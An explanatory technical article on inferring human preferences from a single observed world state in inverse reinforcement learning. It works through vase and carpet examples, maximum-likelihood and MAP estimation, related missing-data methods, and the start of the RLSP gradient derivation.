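# Inverse reinforcement learning from a single observed state

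## The problem and the model of the human

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of working out what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives every situation a number, and a machine learns to act to collect as much reward as it can. In IRL, an observer instead infers the reward function from behaviour. Usually the observer has recordings of the behaviour, such as the routes a driver took. In IRL from a single state, the observer has only the state of the world after someone has been acting in it for a while.

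Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) posed this problem in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, with household robots in mind. They began by observing that people have already arranged their home to suit themselves when a robot arrives, so the arrangement is evidence about what they like.

In the main example, Alice asks her robot to go to a purple door across a room. A vase stands on the shortest path, and Alice forgets to say that it matters. A robot rewarded only for reaching the door will walk straight through the vase. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, a plain-language account of the same work, stress that the robot does this even though it can predict that the vase will break, because nothing in its reward counts against breaking it. Omissions like Alice's are easy to make, because people have a great many preferences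 that their surroundings already satisfy and rarely think to mention them. Someone who rewards a robot waiter for each dish it serves may not think to add that it should not spill oil on the furniture or knock over the cabinet of wine bottles.

But the vase is intact, and Alice has been walking around that room. If she had wanted it broken, she would have broken it. If she hadn't cared either way, she would probably have knocked it over by now, since most careless paths across the room go through it. So she probably cares about the vase and has been stepping around it. The robot can infer this before it moves and without asking her.

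The argument works only for things that Alice's preferences would have changed. The robot learns little about whether Alice likes walking on the carpets in the room, because the room would look the same either way. A dusty vase is no sign that she values dust, because dust settles there unless she cares enough to clean it. A basket of apples beside an apple tree is better evidence of what she wants, because apples do not get into baskets unless somebody picks them. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, state the general requirement that the robot separate the aspects of the state that the user could not control from those that the user deliberately designed. To do that, it needs a model of how the room changes and a model of how Alice acts in it.

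### The room as a Markov decision process

The model of the room is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of acting step by step in an uncertain world. It has five parts:

- a set of states, each a full description of the room at one moment (where Alice is standing, whether the vase is whole);
- a set of actions, such as a step in some direction or staying put;
- the dynamics $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
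- a reward function $r$;
- a horizon $T$, the number of time steps.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the present state came about.

Shah and colleagues restrict the reward to a simple form. A handful of features $f(s)$ describe each state in numbers, and the reward is their weighted sum:

$$r(s;\theta) = \theta^\top f(s) = \theta_1 f_1(s) + \theta_2 f_2(s) + \dots$$

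In the vase room, the features are the number of broken vases, whether Alice is standing on a carpet, and whether she is at each of the doors. Suppose the weights are 1 for being at her favourite door, −1 for each broken vase, and 0 for carpet. Then standing at her favourite door with one vase broken gives a reward of 1 − 1 = 0. Learning what Alice wants means learning the weights $\theta$ (theta).

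The reward depends on the state and not on the action, so movement itself carries no penalty. When Alice walks around the vase, she loses only the reward she would have collected by reaching the door sooner. Because she collects reward at every step, a vase that stays broken keeps reducing her total reward for as long as she is in the room.

A policy $\pi_t(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that Alice takes action $a$ when she is in state $s$ at time $t$. The time matters because the horizon is finite: with one step left there is no point in setting out for a distant door. Acting under a policy produces a trajectory, an alternating sequence of states and actions. Shah and colleagues number its steps so that time 0 is the moment the robot looks, and everything Alice did has a negative time:

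$$\tau = (s_{-T},\, a_{-T},\, s_{-T+1},\, a_{-T+1},\, \dots,\, s_{-1},\, a_{-1},\, s_0)$$

The starting state $s_{-T}$ is where Alice began, $T$ steps before the robot looked. The observed state $s_0$ is the last state of Alice's trajectory and the first state of the robot's own. (Shah and colleagues call it the "initial state" when they have the robot in view and the "final state" when they have Alice in view, which can confuse a reader coming to the paper cold.)

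The problem is now short to state. Given the MDP without its reward function, and given $s_0$, infer $\theta$.

Ordinary IRL tries to infer the same unknown from far more data. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) defines its input as a set of expert trajectories that include every state and action. It gives the example of a robot learning to cross a city from a driver's routes. A robot that only copies the driver's turns has nothing to copy at an intersection the driver never visited, but if it infers that the driver prefers fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a route anywhere. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model of travellers' route preferences that researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips.

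A trajectory of $T$ steps contains $T+1$ states and $T$ actions, and the household robot sees only one of those states. If Alice acted for twenty steps, forty of the forty-one entries are missing, including all her actions. Some earlier methods learned from sequences of states without actions. Shah and colleagues use only a single state, and any compensation for the missing information comes from assuming that the robot already knows the dynamics.

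### A person who usually picks the better action

To infer Alice's reward from her behaviour, the observer needs a rule for how reward leads to behaviour. One candidate is that Alice always takes the best available action, but this assumption fails easily because people don't always do that. After one clumsy step, there may be no reward function of interest that makes her whole trajectory optimal, and the observer would then have to rule them all out.

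The rule also has the opposite defect of permitting too many rewards. Gammelli and colleagues point out that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. Many less trivial rewards also share the same optimal behaviour. IRL is therefore an ill-posed problem, and each method needs some further principle for choosing among the rewards that fit the behaviour.

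Shah and colleagues take their model of the human from Maximum Causal Entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010. It treats the human as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected value. Better actions are therefore more likely, but never certain. Three equations define her behaviour.

$$Q_t(s,a) = \theta^\top f(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s')$$

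$$V_t(s) = \ln \sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a)$$

$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)\big)$$

The first equation gives the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, which is the reward of the state Alice is in plus the average value of the states she might land in next. The second gives the value of being in state $s$. In the ordinary Bellman equations, this is the largest of the $Q$ values. Here it is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, which *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes as a "soft" maximum. It is at least the largest $Q$ value and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. The third equation turns these values into probabilities. Subtracting $V$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

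A procedure called soft value iteration solves these equations backwards in time. Nothing counts after the last step, so $V_1(s) = 0$ for every state. This determines $Q_0$, which determines $V_0$, which determines $Q_{-1}$, and so on back to time $-T$.

A choice between two actions shows how a preference affects the probabilities. Alice is next to the vase and can go straight through it or around it. Suppose she doesn't care about vases, and the straight route has a $Q$ of 3 while the detour, which is slower, has a $Q$ of 2. Then $V = \ln(e^3 + e^2) \approx 3.31$, so she goes straight with probability $e^{3-3.31} \approx 0.73$ and around with probability 0.27. Now suppose broken vases have a negative weight, large enough to lower the $Q$ of the straight route to 0 while the detour stays at 2. Then $V = \ln(e^0 + e^2) \approx 2.13$, and she goes around with probability 0.88. A single crossing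 is weak evidence of whether Alice cares about vases, because she still walks into the vase about 12% of the time if she does and avoids it more than a quarter of the time if she doesn't.

Only the gap between the two values matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. With a gap of 0.1, Alice is close to tossing a coin (52.5% against 47.5%), and with a gap of 5 she picks the better action more than 99% of the time. Doubling every weight widens every gap and makes a Boltzmann-rational person more consistent, whereas it would not change a perfect optimiser's behaviour. Large weights can therefore represent strong preferences or reliable behaviour, and the model has no separate parameter for each. Rawat and Rust write the same equations with an explicit noise parameter $\sigma$, which divides the values before they are exponentiated. As $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero, the person always takes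 the best action, and as it grows, she chooses uniformly at random. The equations above fix $\sigma$ at 1.

The model also avoids the problem that a reward of zero everywhere fits every behaviour equally well. Under this reward, all of Alice's $Q$ values in a given state are equal, so the model predicts that she acts at random. A long record of careful detours around a vase would then be strong evidence against the zero reward.

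The randomness can be interpreted in more than one way. The IRL literature usually assumes that the person maximises her reward plus a bonus for entropy, meaning for keeping her choices unpredictable. Gleave and Toyer treat the bonus as a way to model mistakes, because it lets the observer attribute a suboptimal action to chance and guarantees that no possible behaviour has probability zero. Economists reached the same formulas through models of dynamic discrete choice, in which the person always does what she thinks is best, but her reasons include passing considerations that the observer cannot see. If those considerations follow the bell-like Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution, the choice probabilities are identical. Rawat and Rust find the economists' account more natural, since it is not clear why anybody should care about the entropy of their own policy. The robot's calculation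 is the same under either account. Both accounts also treat the deviations as pure noise, which affects how far one should trust the result, because a robot using this model will mistake errors that always go in the same direction for a preference.

Unlike in simpler models with the same exponential rule, the $V$ in the first equation is the soft value, so Alice plans knowing she will be somewhat erratic later. Bayesian IRL, an earlier method, applied the exponential rule to the values of a perfect planner, in effect describing someone who makes random slips but plans as though she never will. The soft value of a state is also slightly higher when it offers more good options. A state with two equally good actions is worth $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, more than a state with one such action and nothing else worth doing.

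### Fitting rewards to full demonstrations

With a rule for behaviour in hand, the probability of a whole trajectory is a product. It takes the probability of the starting state and multiplies in, for each step, the probability that Alice chose the action she did and the probability that the room responded as it did:

$$p(\tau \mid \theta) = p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

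(Shah and colleagues also include an action $a_0$ that Alice takes in the observed state. With no steps left to influence, all actions there are equally good, so the extra factor is a constant and has no bearing on $\theta$.)

When full demonstrations are available, Maximum Causal Entropy IRL picks the weights $\theta$ that make them most probable. The starting state and the dynamics do not depend on $\theta$, so it only needs to maximise the sum of the log probabilities of Alice's actions. An algorithm can start with a guess at the weights, then repeatedly solve for the policy they imply, compare that policy with the demonstrations, and adjust the weights slightly.

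The comparison uses feature counts, which are the totals of each feature along a trajectory, such as the number of steps Alice spent on carpet or the number of steps during which a vase lay broken. If the demonstrations show less time with broken vases than the current policy would produce, the weight on broken vases goes down, and if they show more time at the door, the weight on the door goes up. The adjustments stop when the fitted policy matches the demonstrator's feature counts on average. Gleave and Toyer explain that this is a sensible place to stop because reward is a weighted sum of features, so a policy with the same expected counts as Alice earns the same expected reward under her true weights, even if the robot hasn't found those exact weights.

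Many policies can share the same feature counts. Maximum likelihood selects the most random of them, the one with the highest causal entropy, which gives the method its name. "Causal" means that the calculation measures the randomness of each action given only what the person knew when she took it. A 2008 predecessor, Maximum Entropy IRL, made a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, and Gammelli and colleagues extend that formula to uncertain environments by multiplying in the dynamics. Gleave and Toyer show that this extension makes a high-reward trajectory likely even when reaching it took luck, so the model human takes a risky shortcut over a safe road because the shortcut would be excellent if it succeeded. An observer using that formula would misread an ordinary cautious person. The two methods agree when the environment involves no chance.

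Some evidence supports the approach as a description of people. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues fitted the early version to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and that it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths they had held back for testing. But taxi drivers are a favourable case because they are practised at a task with a clear aim, so this result does not show how well the same equations describe someone living in her own house.

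The trajectory formula requires all of Alice's actions, and the household robot observed none of them. Shah and colleagues keep the same model of Alice but assume the observer sees only $s_0$, so they add up the probabilities of all the histories that could have ended in that state.

### What the robot must know beforehand

To compute that sum, the robot needs four things besides $s_0$, none of which it can get by looking at the room.

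To infer preferences from a single state, the robot needs to know the environment's dynamics. Suppose a toy train is running around a track in the room. Its position when the robot looks is not evidence of anyone's wishes, but the robot can only tell this if it knows that the train moves by itself. Shah and colleagues say that without dynamics, it is hard to know whether humans brought about some feature of the state. The robot can't learn the dynamics from the observation itself, because a single state doesn't show how one state leads to another.

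The robot also needs to be given the features. Shah and colleagues write them by hand, so someone has already decided that people might care about broken vases, and the robot infers only how much and in which direction. Lindner and colleagues argue that one state holds too little information for a flexible function to learn its own features. The likely result would be a degenerate reward that gives 1 to the observed state and 0 to every other.

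The inference also depends on the horizon $T$, how long Alice has been acting before the state is observed. An intact vase is much stronger evidence about her preferences if she has been crossing the room all year than if she walked in a moment ago.

Finally, the robot needs the starting state $s_{-T}$, or failing that, a probability distribution over it. Two apples in a basket are evidence that the human picked apples if the basket started empty, but little evidence if it started with two. When the robot knows nothing about the starting state, Shah and colleagues let it treat every state as equally likely.

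The paper assumes known dynamics and hand-written features to test whether the idea works at all, and it describes both assumptions as unrealistic. Errors in the horizon or starting state can also mislead the robot.

### An observed state is not a goal state

An older way of getting a robot to learn from a single state is easy to confuse with this one. A designer can pick a state and instruct the robot to bring it about. Gammelli and colleagues describe policies of this kind, which take a target, such as a position for a robot arm's gripper, as part of their input. Because the designer chose the state as an instruction, the robot can treat all of it, or at least the part the designer specified, as wanted.

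The observed state is the one the environment happened to be in when the robot was switched on, so it mixes what Alice worked for with incidental details such as the dust, where she was standing, and the train's position on its track. Treating this state as a goal would also be pointless in practice, because the robot is already there and could only hold everything still, including the train.

The two readings differ most clearly when Alice is partway through a job. If the robot treats the scene with two apples in the basket as a goal, the job is finished. If it treats the scene as evidence, it can infer a positive weight on apples in baskets, and a third apple is worth picking under that reward.

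## How likely one observed state is under a given reward

A room can reach the same state by many routes. Alice may be standing at the door with the vase intact behind her because she walked around it on the left, or on the right, or because she spent most of the time at the window. The robot can't tell which of these happened. But only one of them did, so the probability that the room ends up in the observed state $s_0$ is the sum of the probabilities of all the trajectories that end there. Shah and colleagues obtain it by summing the trajectory formula over everything the robot did not see:

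$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

Statisticians call this marginalisation. The sum runs over every starting state, every action and every state in between, while $s_0$ stays fixed at the state the robot observes. A past that the dynamics don't allow adds nothing to the sum, because at least one of its transition probabilities is zero. If the robot knows the starting state, the factor $p(s_{-T})$ in the trajectory formula is 1 for that state and 0 for all others.

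Read as a function of $\theta$ with $s_0$ held fixed, this quantity is the likelihood of the reward weights. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the set of weights that makes the observed state most probable:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \, \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta)$$

With full demonstrations, the logarithm turns a product into a sum with one term for each of Alice's actions. With a single observed state, the logarithm applies to a sum over possible pasts and can't be split into a separate term for each past, and the log-likelihood can have several peaks as a function of $\theta$. The number of pasts also grows quickly with their length. If Alice has five actions and the room is fully predictable, there are about 95 trillion action sequences of twenty steps from a single known start. An algorithm can avoid listing them by working through the past one time step at a time, but in a very small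 room they can all be written out.

### A vase that Alice could have broken

Suppose the room contains only a vase, which starts intact. At each step Alice either steps on it or walks past it. Once it breaks, it stays broken whatever she does. The only feature is 1 when the vase is broken and 0 when it is whole, so $\theta$ is her reward for each time step with a broken vase. She wants the vase whole if $\theta$ is negative and broken if it is positive.

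Take $T = 2$, so that Alice has acted twice before the robot looks. The dynamics involve no chance and the starting state is known, so, as Gleave and Toyer show, the probability of each possible trajectory is the exponential of its total reward, divided by the sum of those exponentials over all possible trajectories. There are four:

| First action | Second action | Time steps with a broken vase | Total reward | Exponential |
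|---|---|---|---|---|
| walks past | walks past | 0 | $0$ | $1$ |
| walks past | steps on it | 1 | $\theta$ | $e^{\theta}$ |
| steps on it | walks past | 2 | $2\theta$ | $e^{2\theta}$ |
| steps on it | steps on it | 2 | $2\theta$ | $e^{2\theta}$ |

Only the first trajectory leaves the vase whole, so

$$p(\text{intact} \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\theta} + 2e^{2\theta}}$$

If Alice is indifferent ($\theta = 0$), this probability is 0.25, since she acts at random and has to miss the vase twice. It is 0.61 at $\theta = -1$ and 0.05 at $\theta = +1$. The soft value equations give the same numbers in more steps. At $\theta = -1$, Alice walks past the vase with probability 0.83 on her first action and 0.73 on her second, and the product is 0.61. She is more careful at first because breaking the vase on her first action incurs two time steps of penalty, while breaking it on her second incurs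 only one. This difference follows from the assumption that her plan ends when the robot looks. A snapshot taken partway through a longer plan needs a different calculation.

If a robot initially assigns equal probability to these three values of $\theta$ and none to any others, then after observing the state it assigns 67% to $-1$, 27% to $0$ and 6% to $+1$.

A broken vase would have been weaker evidence about Alice's preferences, because carelessness would probably have broken it even if she were indifferent. The probability of finding the vase broken is 0.75 if Alice is indifferent and 0.95 if $\theta = +1$, so a broken vase favours $\theta = +1$ over indifference by a factor of only 1.26. An intact vase favours $\theta = -1$ over indifference by a factor of 2.44.

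The evidence from an intact vase also grows with the length of the past, as Shah and colleagues point out. For a general horizon the denominator becomes $1 + e^{\theta} + 2e^{2\theta} + 4e^{3\theta} + \dots + 2^{T-1}e^{T\theta}$, which gives these probabilities of an intact vase:

| Horizon $T$ | Alice indifferent ($\theta = 0$) | Alice dislikes breakage ($\theta = -1$) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
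| 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.54 | 4.35 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.43 | 440 |

If Alice is indifferent to breaking the vase ($\theta = 0$), the probability that it is still intact halves with every step. At $\theta = -1$, the probability levels off at about 0.42. For any $\theta$ between $-\ln 2$ (about $-0.69$) and 0, it falls towards zero as the past gets longer, even though Alice would rather keep the vase whole. This happens because she has two equally good actions at every step once the vase is broken, and the soft value adds $\ln 2$ per step for that choice, which outweighs a weaker dislike. People probably don't value a broken vase for this reason, so this part of the result has more to do with the equations than with people.

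### Why the best-fitting weight is infinite

The maximum-likelihood problem has no solution in this room. As $\theta$ falls, the probability of an intact vase rises from 0.61 at $-1$ to 0.95 at $-3$ and 0.993 at $-5$, and it approaches 1 without reaching it. For any finite weight, a more negative one makes the intact vase more likely, because it makes an accidental break less likely. Maximizing the likelihood would therefore push the estimate of Alice's dislike of broken vases to infinity, even though the robot has evidence from only two steps.

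This is a familiar problem in statistics. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, gives the example of a player who beats another five times in a row. The estimated probability that she wins the next game is 1, and the estimated gap in ability is infinite, though five games can't justify either. *Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families* (2018) gives the general condition for a large class of models: no maximum-likelihood estimate exists in the ordinary sense when the observed data lie on the boundary of what the model allows. In the vase room, the number of time steps with a broken vase can be 0, 1 or 2, and an intact vase means that it was 0, which is on the boundary. A broken vase causes the same problem in the other direction, because the likelihood keeps rising as $\theta$ grows.

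Some states have a finite best-fitting weight. If Alice had time to put five apples in a basket but put in two, a huge positive weight on apples would predict five and a very negative one would predict none, so the best weight lies in between. But many of the preferences a household robot most needs to learn concern things that never happened in the house, such as breakages and spills. The observed count of these is zero, the lowest possible, so no finite weight fits best.

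The remedy is a prior, a probability distribution $p(\theta)$ that describes which weights are plausible before the robot looks. Bayes' rule combines it with the likelihood to give the posterior, the distribution over weights after the observation:

$$p(\theta \mid s_0) = \frac{p(s_0 \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(s_0)}$$

The peak of the posterior is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Since the denominator does not depend on $\theta$,

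$$\theta_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\max_\theta \big[ \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) + \ln p(\theta) \big]$$

Shah and colleagues use a Gaussian prior in their experiments. If it is centred at zero with standard deviation $\sigma_\theta$, the second term is $-\theta^2 / 2\sigma_\theta^2$ plus a constant, which is a penalty on large weights known as ridge regularisation. Changing the weight from $-5$ to $-10$ can increase the likelihood of an intact vase very little, but it quadruples the penalty, so a finite maximum now exists.

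For $T = 2$, the MAP estimate is $-0.73$ with a standard deviation of 1 and $-1.87$ with a standard deviation of 3. Both estimates use the same observation of the vase, which determines the sign of the weight, but its size depends much on the designer's prior. A longer past helps less with the size than the table of likelihood ratios might suggest. With a standard deviation of 1, the estimate moves from $-0.40$ at $T = 1$ to $-0.92$ at $T = 3$, and only to $-1.16$ at $T = 10$. After ten steps the robot has very good reason to reject indifference, but it still can't easily distinguish a weight of $-1$ from one of $-2$, because the intact vase is only about twice as likely under $-2$ as under $-1$.

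A single estimate doesn't show this uncertainty, but the full posterior would. Under the narrower prior and $T = 2$, the posterior probability that Alice dislikes broken vases at all is about 83%, up from 50% before the robot observed the state. Shah and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that samples from the posterior. It proposes a small change to the current weights, solves for the policy that the new weights imply, and accepts the change with a probability that depends on the likelihood times prior of the new weights compared with that of the current ones. In early trials it was slower and noisier than searching for the posterior's peak, so they did not test it further. They suggest that a robot with the full posterior could act cautiously where a weight is uncertain, or ask Alice about it.

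### A carpet that keeps no footprints

Now give the room a second feature. Alice starts at one door and reaches the opposite door in two steps, crossing either by the carpet or by the bare floor next to it. Let $\phi$ be her reward for being on the carpet. She takes the carpet with probability $e^{\phi}/(1+e^{\phi})$ and the floor with probability $1/(1+e^{\phi})$. Both routes end with her at the far door and a carpet that looks as it did before, so the likelihood is their sum:

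$$p(s_0 \mid \phi) = \frac{e^{\phi}}{1+e^{\phi}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{\phi}} = 1$$

The likelihood of the observed state is 1 for every value of $\phi$, so the posterior is the same as the prior, and with a Gaussian prior centred at zero the MAP estimate is zero. Alice's preference may affect her behaviour a great deal (at $\phi = 5$ she takes the carpet more than 99% of the time), but it only changes how probability is split between the two possible pasts, and the likelihood sums over both.

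A carpet that shows footprints would provide the same kind of evidence as the vase. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes a goal that people can reach by a paved path or across a pristine carpet. Because walking on the carpet would have left marks, a robot can infer from its condition that people have been avoiding it.

### Inference from incomplete records

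The household robot's problem is an extreme case of an earlier IRL problem, learning from demonstrations with parts missing. Mai, Low and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, studied taxi journeys in which the GPS signal drops out. One common remedy, expectation maximisation, fills the gaps with routes that are likely under the current guess at the reward, refits the reward, and repeats. When the researchers sampled too few routes for each gap, this could do worse than ignoring the gaps. They got better results by computing the total probability, over all routes, of getting from the last recorded state before a gap to the first one after it. This is the same kind of sum as $p(s_0 \mid \theta)$, but the household robot's gap extends back to the starting state, so ignoring it would leave the robot nothing to learn from.

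Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, combined such a sum with a prior so that a robot could learn to sort onions by watching a person partly hidden by nearby objects. Their method was faster and more accurate than one based on expectation maximisation. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead estimates how much information the unrecorded observations may hold, without trying to reconstruct them. One sign that something is missing is that an expert acted differently on two occasions that look identical in the record, but a single state doesn't allow that comparison.

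Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, gave the most general version, and Shah and colleagues describe IRL from a single state as an instance of it. In the 2017 paper's motivating example, a commuter also called Alice can travel to work through several kinds of scenery. The question is whether an observer who knows only how long her commute took can infer anything about the scenery she likes.

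The observer in this setting sees a summary $y$ of each trajectory. A summary function gives the probability $P(y \mid \tau)$ of seeing that summary if the full trajectory was $\tau$. For $N$ independent trajectories, the exact likelihood is

$$L(\theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{\tau} P(y_i \mid \tau)\, p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

For the household robot, $N$ is 1 and the summary function keeps only the last state. $P(y \mid \tau)$ is then 1 for trajectories that end in $s_0$ and 0 for all others, and the formula reduces to the sum over pasts. But Kangasrääsiö and Kaski assume that the person acts optimally, whereas Shah and colleagues assume that she is Boltzmann-rational. An optimal Alice would always leave the vase intact under any negative $\theta$, so an intact vase would fit a weight of $-0.01$ as well as a weight of $-100$.

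Because the exact sum quickly becomes too long, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski offer two approximations. The Monte Carlo estimate simulates many trajectories under a candidate $\theta$ and averages the probability that each would have produced the observed summary. In the vase room with $T = 2$ and $\theta = -1$, about 610 of 1,000 simulated pasts would end with the vase intact, which gives the correct probability of 0.61. The estimate is unreliable for rare observations. With $T = 10$ and an indifferent Alice, the true probability is about 0.001, and there is a 38% chance that none of 1,000 simulated pasts ends with the vase intact, which would make the estimate zero. To prevent this, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski add one divided by the number of simulations to each estimate. Here that adds 0.001, which is about as large as the true probability.

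Exact matches become rarer still as states get more detailed, and no simulated past will reproduce the position of every cup in a real kitchen. The second approximation, approximate Bayesian computation, accepts near matches. It measures the discrepancy between the simulated and observed summaries and uses the probability that this discrepancy falls below a threshold. Somebody has to choose the measure, and one that counted displaced cups but ignored cracked ones would hide any evidence that Alice dislikes cracks.

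Kangasrääsiö and Kaski tested all three versions in a grid where an agent travels from a random cell on the edge to a goal in the centre. The cells differ in terrain (say, swamp or forest), and the unknown weights set how much the agent dislikes each type. The observer sees only the starting cell and the number of steps to the goal. The number of steps is informative because an agent that hates swamp will detour from some cells and go directly from others. On grids of 9 by 9 and 11 by 11 cells, both approximations recovered the weights about as accurately as the exact method, and all three did better than random guesses. The approximations still worked on larger grids where the exact sum was too slow. In one example, the data constrained the ratio between two weights well but left their overall scale uncertain.

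These results come from simulated agents that behaved as the model assumed. The observer had a set of journeys from different starting cells (200 in the test of computing time). The method depends on the contrast between cells, which a single journey would not show.

Their other study used data that an earlier team had recorded from real people searching for an item in a drop-down menu. The observations were the time each search took and whether the menu contained the item. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski used these to fit a model of a user whose reward falls with every millisecond spent. They estimated that each eye fixation lasts about 260 milliseconds, that selecting an item adds about 50 milliseconds, and that the user recalls the whole menu layout with probability 0.8. The last two estimates were quite uncertain.

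The fitted model closely reproduced the average search times, predicting 980 milliseconds against a measured 970 when the item was present and 430 against 470 when it was absent. It was less accurate on the number of eye movements, which was not used in the fit. It predicted 3.1 per search against a measured 2.2 when the item was present, and 1.4 against 1.9 when it was absent. A model can therefore match the summary closely while getting the unseen behaviour that produced it partly wrong. Similarly, a household robot could explain an intact vase by past behaviour that Alice would never have engaged in.

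### Choosing a state or ending up in it

Jeon and colleagues propose a different likelihood for the same observation. Their framework, reward-rational choice, treats every piece of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, even if the person did not think of it as one. For example, someone who switches a robot off has chosen that over letting it continue. The designer specifies the options and a grounding function, which maps each option to a trajectory, or a distribution over trajectories, whose reward the robot can evaluate. The person picks an option with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \bar{R})$, where $\bar{R}$ is the option's average reward and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose options with higher average reward.

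If the feedback is an observed state, the options are all the states the world could be in. Each state stands for the uniform distribution over the trajectories that end in it. When a robot finds shoes lined up at the entrance, it treats the row of shoes as something a person picked in preference to other arrangements:

$$p_{\text{choice}}(s_0 \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \bar{R}(s_0)\big)}{\sum_{s} \exp\big(\beta\, \bar{R}(s)\big)}$$

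In the vase room with $T = 2$, $\theta = -1$ and $\beta = 1$, the intact vase has one past, with a total reward of 0. The broken vase has three, with total rewards of $-1$, $-2$ and $-2$, which average $-5/3$. The probability of an intact vase is therefore $1/(1 + e^{-5/3}) = 0.84$, compared with 0.61 from the sum over pasts.

Most of the gap comes from counting. The sum gives the broken vase a weight of $e^{-1} + 2e^{-2} = 0.64$ because it adds up all three ways of breaking it. Averaging gives it $e^{-5/3} = 0.19$, as though there were one way, of middling reward. A factor of 3 in this difference is the number of pasts. The remaining factor of 1.13 arises because the exponential of an average is smaller than the average of the exponentials, so the mildest past, in which the vase broke late, counts for less. Jeon and colleagues note that the two readings would agree only if probability were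 linear in reward instead of exponential. (With a uniform average, every state would also need to have the same number of pasts.)

The difference matters most when Alice is indifferent ($\theta = 0$). Averaging then makes all states equally likely, so an intact vase has probability 0.5 whatever the horizon, while the sum gives 0.25 after two steps and 0.001 after ten. Under the choice reading, an intact vase can therefore never favour any $\theta$ over indifference by more than a factor of 2, even if Alice has been walking around it for years. The vase was informative because a careless person would probably have broken it by now, and the choice reading discards that reasoning. The uniform average also ignores the dynamics, since it counts a past that needed an unlikely accident as much as an ordinary one.

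Counting has its own weakness, because the number of pasts depends on how the designer divides behaviour into actions. If Alice had two interchangeable ways of walking past the vase and still only one of stepping on it, an indifferent Alice would leave it whole with probability 0.44 after two steps instead of 0.25, even though neither the vase nor her preferences had changed. Averaging is less sensitive to such decisions, and it may describe a person better when she has the final arrangement in mind, as with the shoes. The sum is the better model for things that survive because somebody kept avoiding them.

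Reward-rational choice has become a common way to describe human feedback. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it for demonstrations, comparisons and presses of an off switch, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses it for six kinds of feedback, none of which is an observed state. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) lists the observed state among the sources that researchers have explored only in isolation. The framework is appealing partly because a robot can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their likelihoods, provided that each depends only on the reward. The sum over pasts is also a likelihood and can be multiplied with the others in the same way, so this is not a reason to prefer the average.

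## Computing the best-fitting reward by simulating the past

Writing out every past works for the vase room, but four actions over 20 steps give $4^{20}$ action sequences, about 1.1 trillion. The robot would also have to redo the sum each time it tried new reward weights, because the weights determine how probable each past is.

Shah and Krasheninnikov describe a method that would work if computing time were unlimited. The robot would run ordinary IRL on every past that could have led to the observed state, then pool the resulting reward functions, giving more weight to those that explain more pasts. Shah and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm for small worlds, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). RLSP pools the gradients that IRL would compute for each past, rather than the final reward functions, without having to list the pasts.

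The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each reward weight. Each slope measures how fast $\ln p(s_0 \mid \theta)$ rises as that weight increases. Gradient ascent starts from a guess at the weights, changes each weight by a small amount proportional to its slope, recalculates the slopes, and repeats until they are close to zero.

### The gradient is an average over possible pasts

The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity itself. For a single trajectory this means that $\nabla_\theta\, p(\tau \mid \theta) = p(\tau \mid \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta)$. The likelihood of the observed state is a sum over trajectories, so its gradient is the sum of theirs:

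$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{p(s_0 \mid \theta)} \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

For a trajectory that ends in $s_0$, the ratio $p(\tau \mid \theta)/p(s_0 \mid \theta)$ is the probability that this trajectory is what happened, given the observed state and the current weights. So

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

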